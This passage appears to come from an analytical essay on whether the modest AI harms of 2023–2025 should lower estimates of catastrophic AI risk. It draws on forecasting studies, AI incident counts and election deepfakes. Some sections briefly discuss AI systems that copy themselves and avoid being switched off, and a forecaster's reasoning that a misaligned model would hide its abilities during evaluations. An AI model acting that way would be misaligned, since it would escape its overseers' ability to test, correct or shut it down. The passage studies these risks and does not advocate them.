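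The election question is even further from the fears of 2023, because it required an AI to interfere on its own initiative. A campaign that used deepfakes would not count. The concerned group thought such interference only 2% likely, and its median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have been about the same either way. That is surprising, since an AI that swings an election by itself sounds like what they were worried about. Perhaps they already expected AI to seek power, so seeing it do so would have taught them little. The sceptics' median would have risen from 0.10% to 1% if the interference had happened.

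The sceptics often said that they distrusted theoretical arguments and would respond to demonstrations of danger. Harm would therefore have raised their estimate of the risk a lot, at least relative to its starting point. Because they expected no harm, its absence changes their estimate very little. If 2030 arrived without a warning shot, the figures imply that their estimate would fall from 0.1045% to 0.10%.

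Several missing harms together might be stronger evidence than one, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants about combinations of events. If three independent harms were missing, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.94, the combined ratio would be about 0.83. For the earlier example of someone who finds the worried and relaxed views equally likely, that would lower the estimate from 15.5% to about 14%. The real effect is probably smaller because the harms are not independent. If models were too weak to cause one disaster, they were probably too weak to cause the others, so the second and third absences add less evidence than the first.

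These calculations may understate how much events move people. During the two-month study, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The group's median fell by five points, about three times the drop the table implies for reaching 2030 without a warning shot. Three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. Yet the concerned participants had often predicted that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates. If they misjudged how they would respond to new policies, they may also misjudge how they will respond to years without a disaster.

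### Escalating disasters, and an answer that reversed

The participants twice considered how escalating warning shots would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate rose to 37% if the disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on it, their median was 17%, below the group's initial 25%. One participant who took the hour put the risk at 90% if the disasters happened, and another put it at 6%.

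Two growing disasters could reasonably raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk. They would suggest that AI is powerful and that people cannot control it, but they might also frighten governments into acting while there was still time. Which consideration matters more depends on how the forecaster imagines the disasters and the response, and an hour leaves more time to imagine the response.

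Extra thought may not explain the whole reversal. During the study, the researchers clarified that the question covered only harm that AI caused on its own or that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. An attack with a bioweapon that terrorists could build only with AI would count, but the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not. The researchers also excluded falls in share prices. With only seven or eight answers, one or two people can also shift the median a long way.

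Even the direction of the update from the missing harms is uncertain. Based on the ten-minute answers, reaching 2030 without escalating disasters would lower the concerned forecasters' estimate from about 24.6% to 23.3%. Based on the one-hour answers, it would raise the estimate from about 23.1% to 23.4%. Both changes are small, but only the ten-minute answers support treating the absence of escalating disasters as reassuring.

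More thought had the opposite effect on the sceptics. Their median estimate if the disasters happened rose from 0.32% after ten minutes to 1.3% after an hour. They had argued that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger, so two growing disasters would have proved them wrong about both.

### The replication question

The event most likely to narrow the gap between the groups was a finding that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, though this would not itself be a harm. The question named ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether leading models could pose catastrophic risks, but a similar project's conclusion would also count.

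Rosenberg and colleagues paired every concerned participant with every sceptic, making 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question with a 2030 deadline. Even so, the answer would be expected to shrink the median pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

Most of that narrowing would come from a negative answer. If no evaluator had found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 22.8%, because years of progress would have passed without them. So the concerned group did treat a missing ability, rather than a missing harm, as evidence of lower risk. That fits El Louadi's argument from missing precursors better than an argument from missing deepfakes.

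Participants still disagreed about what a positive answer would mean. One sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI that nobody could find would make extinction much more plausible. But one concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. They reasoned that an AI with bad aims and all these abilities would have little reason to reveal the abilities in a test, so one that did was probably safe. This reasoning applies Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn to the test, and on this view, failing such tests would not show that a model is harmless.

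For a positive answer, an evaluator has to find all three abilities, either in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. Evidence that a model can break into computers to get more processing power would show that it can acquire resources, but not whether it can plan its own copying and escape being switched off. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to follow the majority. The question also runs until 31 December 2030. A concerned participant who gave it a 25% chance could easily have expected the abilities to appear after 2025, so a negative answer up to then would have given them little information.

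### A second study with different questions

The participants in the adversarial collaboration may not have thought of the most informative events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better ones. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates, and turned the responses into 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would affect their view of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

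The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would have that effect. A question about a shocking but almost impossible event scores low, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn only that it did not happen.

The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths and society failing to respond effectively. The second highest, 3.6%, went to a question about AI systems taking away people's freedoms by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. These scores are averages across a handful of people, so one or two strong reactions could account for much of a high score.

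The leading question combined a disaster with a failed response. A period without disasters leaves the second half unanswered, because it gives people little chance to see how well society would respond to one. McCaslin and colleagues also found, tentatively, that superforecasters cared more about concrete harms than the experts did, while the experts cared more about AI's abilities and whether people could make it safe. The superforecasters in this study were relatively sceptical of the danger, so, as in the adversarial collaboration, the people who paid most attention to visible harm had the least room to lower their estimates.

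The two studies are too small to describe worried people in general. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who strongly disagreed with each other, and found many of the concerned ones through Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study. Researchers also know little about how accurately people forecast what they would believe after a future event. The studies are better evidence that people could give a high estimate of the risk without predicting disaster by 2025 than they are of exactly how much anyone should update.

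### Forecasts of capability did worse

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of harm, and many have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

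Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to score and had himself argued for fast progress, so his list may not be a fair sample, though the misses were large.

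Although AI became more capable than most forecasters expected, they were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Harm may also lag behind capability if turning an ability into damage takes time, money and people who want to do it.

Fast progress makes missing harms slightly better evidence. Someone who thought in 2023 that capable models would probably cause disasters, but doubted that models would be capable by 2025, could attribute the absence of disasters to weak models. That explanation is less plausible the more capable the models turned out to be. However, Todd's 18 months cover only the last part of 2023–2025, and a high score in mathematics does not show that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

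The same progress also weakens one of the main reasons for low estimates, the belief that the danger is far off. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The groups disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. If progress keeps coming faster than forecast, the sceptics have a reason to bring that date forward and raise their estimates for this century, even if they also treat the missing harms as evidence of lower risk.

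One of the study's capability questions may already have an answer. In spring 2023, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%, that AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The set included the six then-unsolved Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize offered by a mathematics institute. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. Both groups had said that such a solution would hardly change their estimates. The concerned median would be 20% rather than 23.75%, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% rather than 0.10%.

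## What incident counts show about harm from 2023 to 2025

Reports of harm from AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. This does not by itself contradict the argument's second premise, that the harms people feared did not occur or were much smaller than feared. A false citation in a court filing adds as much to the total as a death does, and the total depends on both how much goes wrong and what journalists choose to cover.

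### How an event becomes an incident

The most widely quoted count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020. People submit news stories and other documents, and editors decide which describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. They also ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

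The database includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. It usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked, such as a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down. By the same logic, it omits a chatbot's refusal to help someone make a weapon, so the count cannot show how many people asked for such help. Editors also normally leave out failures in testing and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited.

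The threshold for harm is low. A court filing that a lawyer later corrects can qualify, and so can an unjustified account suspension. But a large campaign may appear as a single incident because, under the guide, editors should not create a new record for every post, image or target.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and picks out events that involve AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident if it caused actual harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or unrelated. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to match, so its figures from before and after that date may not be comparable.

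The OECD counts far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the OECD's average at 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025. Part of the difference comes from the OECD's wider, multilingual search. Differing definitions may also contribute. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no standard definition of an AI incident by July 2025.

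### The rising count

Stanford's annual AI Index uses the AI Incident Database, and its reports give 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 2023 count rose by about a fifth after it was first published. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) originally gave 123, but *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) put the 2024 total 56.4% above the 2023 total, which implies 149. Editors keep adding cases from past years, so recent totals may still grow.

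On these figures, incidents rose by another 55% in 2025. Reuel attributes the earlier rise to wider use of AI and greater public awareness, which leads people to report more. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

The number of reported AI incidents was likely to rise as hundreds of millions of people started using AI, whether or not the technology was becoming more dangerous. In 2023, someone who expected a catastrophe and someone who thought the idea absurd could both have predicted the rise, so it is weak evidence for either view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

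### Incidents per unit of use

Other industries account for growing use by dividing harm by activity. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar measure for generative AI. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did the analysis and has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

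It has one index of incidents and another of use, each an average of several data series set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the numbers of banned accounts and of reports to a US child-protection body. The use index combines the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. The spending series counts double.

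By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level, a drop of about 80%. Trout and colleagues also report narrower comparisons, and these give very different answers:

| Incidents compared with use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per unit of use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 19.6% |
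| AI Incident Database cases and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 2-fold | 25-fold | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 3-fold | 25-fold | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 87.5% |

The large falls all appear in counts based on news reports or lawsuits. Newspapers are unlikely to print nineteen times as many stories about chatbot mistakes just because people use chatbots nineteen times as much, and an error that made headlines in 2023 may have been too ordinary to report in 2025. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. If they are right, some of the 80% fall comes from a smaller share of incidents reaching the database.

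The only comparison within one company, OpenAI, shows a fall of just 12.5%, though it covers a single year. The real risk per message could have fallen by much more, because OpenAI will find more violations if it looks harder for them, and its figures include content that it removed before any damage occurred.

The company tested its result by leaving out data series. When it dropped one series at a time, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. When it dropped two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. In the other version, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, incidents per unit of use rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing company data for 2023, which is plausible, but the company figures still cannot confirm the fall on their own. These tests also cannot detect a bias that several series share, such as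 a tendency for people to stop reporting familiar problems.

The rate probably fell, but nobody knows by how much. Even an 80% fall is compatible with a nearly fourfold rise in total incidents. The total matters more for the second premise, because the fears of 2023 were about how much damage AI would do to the world, regardless of how many people used it harmlessly.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 Google faced a lawsuit over its AI search feature, whose false statements allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Several families have sued AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues think each case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They worry that losses could become heavy-tailed, with a few extreme events accounting for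 much of the total.

The evidence on severity is weaker than the evidence on rates because it consists of a few chosen cases, some unproven. If incidents become four times as common, the worst one will tend to be more serious even if the typical one is not. Better support for the claim that incidents are becoming more serious is that companies now trust AI with more important work, and that its abilities are improving faster than its reliability.

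### Unseen harm and absent harm

A low count is as hard to interpret as a rising one, because many incidents never become public. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported having AI incidents in 2025. If that rate held across just 10,000 organisations, 800 would have had at least one incident, more than twice the database's worldwide total for the year. The share was also 8% in 2024, but the proportion of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

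Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call the Stanford figures severe underestimates, noting that companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and that laws in the European Union and California require reports only of the most serious cases. Counts of lawsuits vary widely by source. Trout and colleagues found 173 suits over generative AI from 2023 to 2025 in one university database, but also cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The second figure may cover more kinds of AI.

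Even a perfect news search would miss harm that never takes the form of an event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam call the database's definition of an incident "eventy" because a risk has to lead to a particular event before it counts. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the think tank CSET, says that tangible harm is easier to detect than intangible harm and produces more consistent data. A car crash is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a gradual loss of privacy.

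Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic answer might be acceptable, but months of them could leave the person more suspicious and alone, with no single moment that anyone would see as harmful. It would also be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the isolation or the isolation led the person to the chatbot. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to study and do not claim to have shown that such harm is common.

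Harm can go unseen, which is a good reason to doubt that small and gradual harms were rare, but it doesn't show that they were widespread. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that no disasters occurred, because disasters are hard to miss. Investigators might still take a long time to establish that AI had played a part in one.

### The harms that did occur

Much of the documented harm was more personal than the most prominent warnings of 2023 and 2024, which were about elections, weapons and agents. Booth reports on a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of harm. By its count, reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. These trends are provisional because the tool's developers have not fully validated it.

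Fraud provides some of the clearest cases. In February 2024 a finance employee transferred $25 million after a video conference in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues, as Williams and Scurrell recount. The criminals needed convincing faces and voices and an employee with the authority to move money, but not a model that could plan a crime. Smaller frauds are harder to count because victims often cannot tell whether the scammer used AI, or which tools. More than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

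AI has also made it easy to create sexual images of people without their consent. Reuel describes a Texas schoolboy who used an app to make fake nude images of a 15-year-old classmate and her friends, then spread them on social media. The same kind of abuse happened on a far larger scale at the end of 2025, after xAI updated its chatbot Grok. People used it to sexualise pictures of real women and children, and one estimate that Booth cites put its output at 6,700 such images an hour, which would be about 160,000 in a day. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted its image tools. Under the database's rules, the whole episode could count as one incident.

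The third kind of harm is suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died in February 2024 after talking at length with a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. According to Reuel, a lawsuit alleges that the service lacked proper safeguards and that the chatbot encouraged him to take his life. It is hard to establish how far the chatbot contributed to his death, and incident records include such allegations even when they are unproven. Trout and colleagues report that the number of similar lawsuits is growing.

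People had warned about some of these harms, especially deepfake fraud. But none of them required an AI that could outwit its developers or design a pathogen, so they are weak evidence that such an AI would be dangerous. The absence of an AI-made pandemic also does not lessen the harm to the families involved.

### Whether "muted" is a fair word

The largest AI incidents were small compared with the damage other technologies cause. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars, roughly a thousand times the tens of millions at stake in the solar company's case. AI companies face copyright claims worth billions, but those concern how they trained their models. A fairer comparison would also adjust for how much each technology is used, as aviation accident rates do,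 but nobody has a reliable way to do that for AI.

Almost any harm looks muted when compared with a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that affect about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but allow for eventual recovery. It places the more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database at the bottom of its scale, among individual and local harms. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would fall far short of the catastrophic threshold, but nobody would call that year's harms muted. By this standard, the second premise would be true almost whatever happened, so it is of little use as evidence.

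Whether the AI harms of 2023–2025 were muted depends on which fear they are compared with. "Muted" is fair for disasters, because nothing in these sources comes close to the 10,000 deaths in three days that counted as a warning shot in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. It is a poor description of fraud and sexual images, which spread quickly and hurt many people. Elections are more disputed. AI-made misinformation appeared in more than a dozen countries in 2024, but, as Reuel notes, many people had expected it to have a greater effect.

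## Election deepfakes

Nearly half of the world's population lived in countries that held major elections in 2024, and by then almost anyone could fake a politician's voice in minutes. That January, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world. At Aspen Digital, which helped election officials and technology companies prepare, Latkowski and Schiller worried that deepfakes of candidates might cause chaos, robocalls might trick people into avoiding their polling places, and AI-written spam might convince voters that their votes would not be counted (*The First AI Elections*).

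AI researchers were worried too. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a large survey in which 86% of them were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. That figure does not show how many expected a fake to change an election result. The concerned forecasters' 2% estimate does not show this either, because it was for the chance that AI would swing an election on its own initiative.

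A deepfake can change an election result only if somebody makes it, voters see it, and it affects how or whether enough of them vote. The main reviews of 2024 mostly counted how many fakes people made, and a few came close to measuring how many people saw them. Measuring whether a fake influenced voters is much harder outside an experiment, and measuring whether it changed the result is harder still, because nobody can rerun an election without the fake.

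### What the reviews of 2024 found

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections that WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the database featured a hired actor and was not AI-generated.

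These estimates are for single fakes. A group that wants one recording can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a thousand recordings at $300 each would cost $300,000, and AI could produce them for almost nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that the fakes people noticed did not require AI, but weaker evidence about what large numbers of fakes would do. Trackers do not show fakes on that scale, however. A list the German Marshall Fund began in September 2023 had 133 entries.

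Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted fakes that went viral, which comes closer to measuring exposure. According to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), they confirmed 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They found far more in the US presidential campaign but still called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

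Samuel Stockwell of the institute told a UK parliamentary committee that this research had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* gives two main reasons: there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it. Still, counting viral posts could not reveal a shift of half a percentage point in the vote, which can decide a close race.

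The most quoted figure comes from Meta. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) reports a statement by Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during major election periods. If "all" includes false posts about health or celebrities, AI's share of political misinformation alone would be higher. The figure also counts ratings rather than views, and it leaves out AI content that fact-checkers did not recognise. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, but the figure would have to be far too low for AI to have dominated.

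Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, reach a similar verdict from examples rather than a sample or count. The year's best-known fake was a robocall in which Joe Biden's cloned voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and they doubt it made much difference. They are less sure about a fake recording of a politician discussing vote rigging, which spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

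Most of their article is about campaigns that used AI to reach voters. A little-known candidate for governor of Tokyo had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions, and came fifth out of 56. Jason Palmer, a fringe candidate, beat Biden in the Democratic primary in American Samoa, and Schneier and Sanders partly credit AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. If they are right, AI may have helped change a result in 2024, but in a tiny contest and not in the way people had feared.

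### AI use in four-fifths of countries

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, published findings that sound much more alarming. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of them. Of these incidents, 69% were described as harmful.

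These findings are compatible with the others because they mostly concern how AI was used. The panel found 215 incidents, or about four per country, and a single image could count as one. A country can easily have four reported deepfakes without the election result changing. The panel collected the incidents from media reports, so "harmful" reflects how people described an incident, not how many votes it changed. IPIE (2025) acknowledged when announcing the results that AI's effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

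Even counts of use depend heavily on definitions. An earlier Turing Institute study, described in King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. But that study counted interference, while the IPIE counted any reported political use, including by candidates. Many of the 112 elections had also not yet taken place. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) sorts the uses that trackers recorded in 2024 into types that include informing, campaigning and dissenting as well as disinforming and defaming, so a total that combines them is a poor measure of harm.

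All of these counts miss AI use that nobody noticed. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* points out that campaigns often have little reason to disclose it. The most convincing fakes are also the least likely to end up in a database. These omissions matter most for fakes aimed at small audiences, such as a private chat group or the voters in a local race. A fake that swung a national election would usually have to reach many people, including journalists and the candidate's opponents, who would have strong reasons to expose it.

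### Why the fakes seem to have done so little

One explanation is that people who wanted to mislead voters already had good enough tools. In 2024 somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words. Somebody else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi to make him seem to predict his opponent's victory. Researchers call such edits cheap fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

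Those ratios might only mean that propagandists had not yet learned to use AI. A Microsoft report from August 2024, which the Atlantic Council (2024) quotes, is better evidence because it covers groups that had tried it. Nearly all of them wanted to use AI, but many had gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and false statements under trusted logos.

Cheap fakes explain why AI added little, but misinformation of any kind would struggle to change votes. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because demand limits its effect. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they can find plenty of false ones without AI. More misinformation therefore competes for the same attention, mostly among partisans whose votes are not in doubt. Undecided voters are also hard to reach, and AI makes fakes cheaper to produce without making people look at them.

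There is a lot of evidence that mass persuasion is hard. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2017 analysis by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. CREST's *Disinformation* adds that very few Americans are directly exposed to organised influence operations, though hardly anyone has studied such operations in conflict zones.

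These experiments tested ordinary political messages, mainly in the United States, where most voters know which side they are on. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument may apply best to polarised, close races between parties that are equally good at reaching voters. The argument applies less well to a false message that polling stations have closed, which can keep people from voting without changing their opinions. Stockwell sees that kind of fake as a future risk, along with fakes in local elections, where voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

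Companies and officials also prepared. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) credits AI companies with tightening their rules, monitoring misuse and directing voters to reliable sources. In the month before the US election, Meta refused 590,000 requests for AI images of President Biden and the presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Officials also punished the most famous offence, the Biden robocall. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the call took 20 minutes and cost $1 to create, and the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the stunt on a similar scale. The penalties may have deterred others, or the call may not have worked.

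The evidence that safeguards worked is weaker than the evidence about persuasion. Frazier relies largely on the companies' own reports, and a refused request does not show that the user meant harm or failed to get the image elsewhere. OpenAI rejected a quarter of a million image requests, but Schneier and Sanders think its ban on political uses was ineffective because political use was widespread anyway. The R Street Institute's *AI and elections* says most state rules on election deepfakes are too new to judge, and a federal court struck down California's ban on deceptive ones.

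*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. Influencers and consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because undisclosed fakes carried legal and reputational risks. This could explain why so many of the 2024 cases were openly artificial. It applies much less to foreign agents and anonymous accounts, which have little reputation to lose.

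### The elections of 2025 and 2026

If deepfakes had little effect in 2024 only because they were new and rare, they should have mattered more as they became common. The Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, reported that in the elections of 2025 people used AI for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and disinformation that was more sophisticated and harder to debunk. Some also tried to corrupt the data that chatbots draw on, so that the chatbots would repeat false claims to voters. These uses are new, but they provide little evidence of how many votes changed.

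The use of AI in political ads grew enormously in the US midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* described the first 33 ads the project had identified as made or enhanced with AI, 48% of which carried a disclaimer. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total by September at 164 or more, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported an October count of 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Better tracking may account for some of this 2,700-fold increase in spending, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

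Many of the ads were the kind people had feared in 2024. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads with defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. One group posted six AI-generated ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico talks about reckoning with his whiteness and masculinity while a woman hurries three children past him.

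Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, whose party had suffered heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Conservative or Republican sponsors were behind 70% of the AI ads identified by May.

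The losses don't prove that the ads failed, since Talarico might have won by more without them. But 2026 is a better test than 2024 in one respect. Sponsors paid to put these ads in front of voters, so a lack of reach is a poor explanation for any lack of effect. The remaining explanation is that political ads rarely change many votes, whether or not they are made with AI, as the earlier field experiments suggest.

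Safeguards are also a less convincing explanation for 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots at the Brennan Center for Justice. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Ahmed also describes a case in which monitoring worked, but late. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation only after it had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operation overcame the problem of reach by using the existing audiences of real publications.

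### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a faked video, a chatbot can answer a particular person's objections. *Don't Panic Yet* reviews experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about the HPV vaccine, strengthened support for climate action and lowered prejudice against undocumented immigrants. These conversations changed opinions on subjects where people are often stubborn, which is better evidence of persuasion than the deepfake counts.

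It is less clear that such conversations would win an election. The participants were paid to talk to the AI, whereas voters can end the conversation whenever they like. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, quoted in the review, found that AI could be as persuasive per person as human persuaders when people had to pay attention, but that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale up. AI was also not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages.

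Facts seem to account for much of the effect. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI greatly reduced belief in false conspiracies but did not reduce belief in real ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. That is reassuring if it means AI is mainly good at arguing for the truth, but *Don't Panic Yet* acknowledges that a model can also support a dubious conclusion with selectively chosen true facts.

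A company whose chatbot people already consult doesn't have to find an audience, as a campaign does. So far that audience is small for elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports research showing that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. In another study it describes, answers about when, where and how to vote were generally 92–95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. A wrong answer about a polling place could keep someone from voting even if nobody tried to persuade them.

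The limited harm from deepfakes so far is therefore not conclusive evidence about what persuasive chatbots will do. In 2024, simple fakes made without AI were a good substitute for AI video, but there has never been an affordable way to replace a patient, well-informed conversation with each of a million voters. If many people come to rely on chatbots for political advice, the limits on reach that protected earlier elections will be weaker.

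### What deepfakes can say about catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could kill a large share of humanity or take control from it do not depend on deepfakes working. A pathogen could spread, or an AI could seize control by hacking, even if deepfakes persuaded no one. In the earlier example of someone who finds a worried and a relaxed view of AI equally likely, suppose the chance that a deepfake would clearly decide a national election by 2025 was 10% on the worried view and 8% on the relaxed one. The absence of such a case would lower that person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 15.5% to 15.3%.

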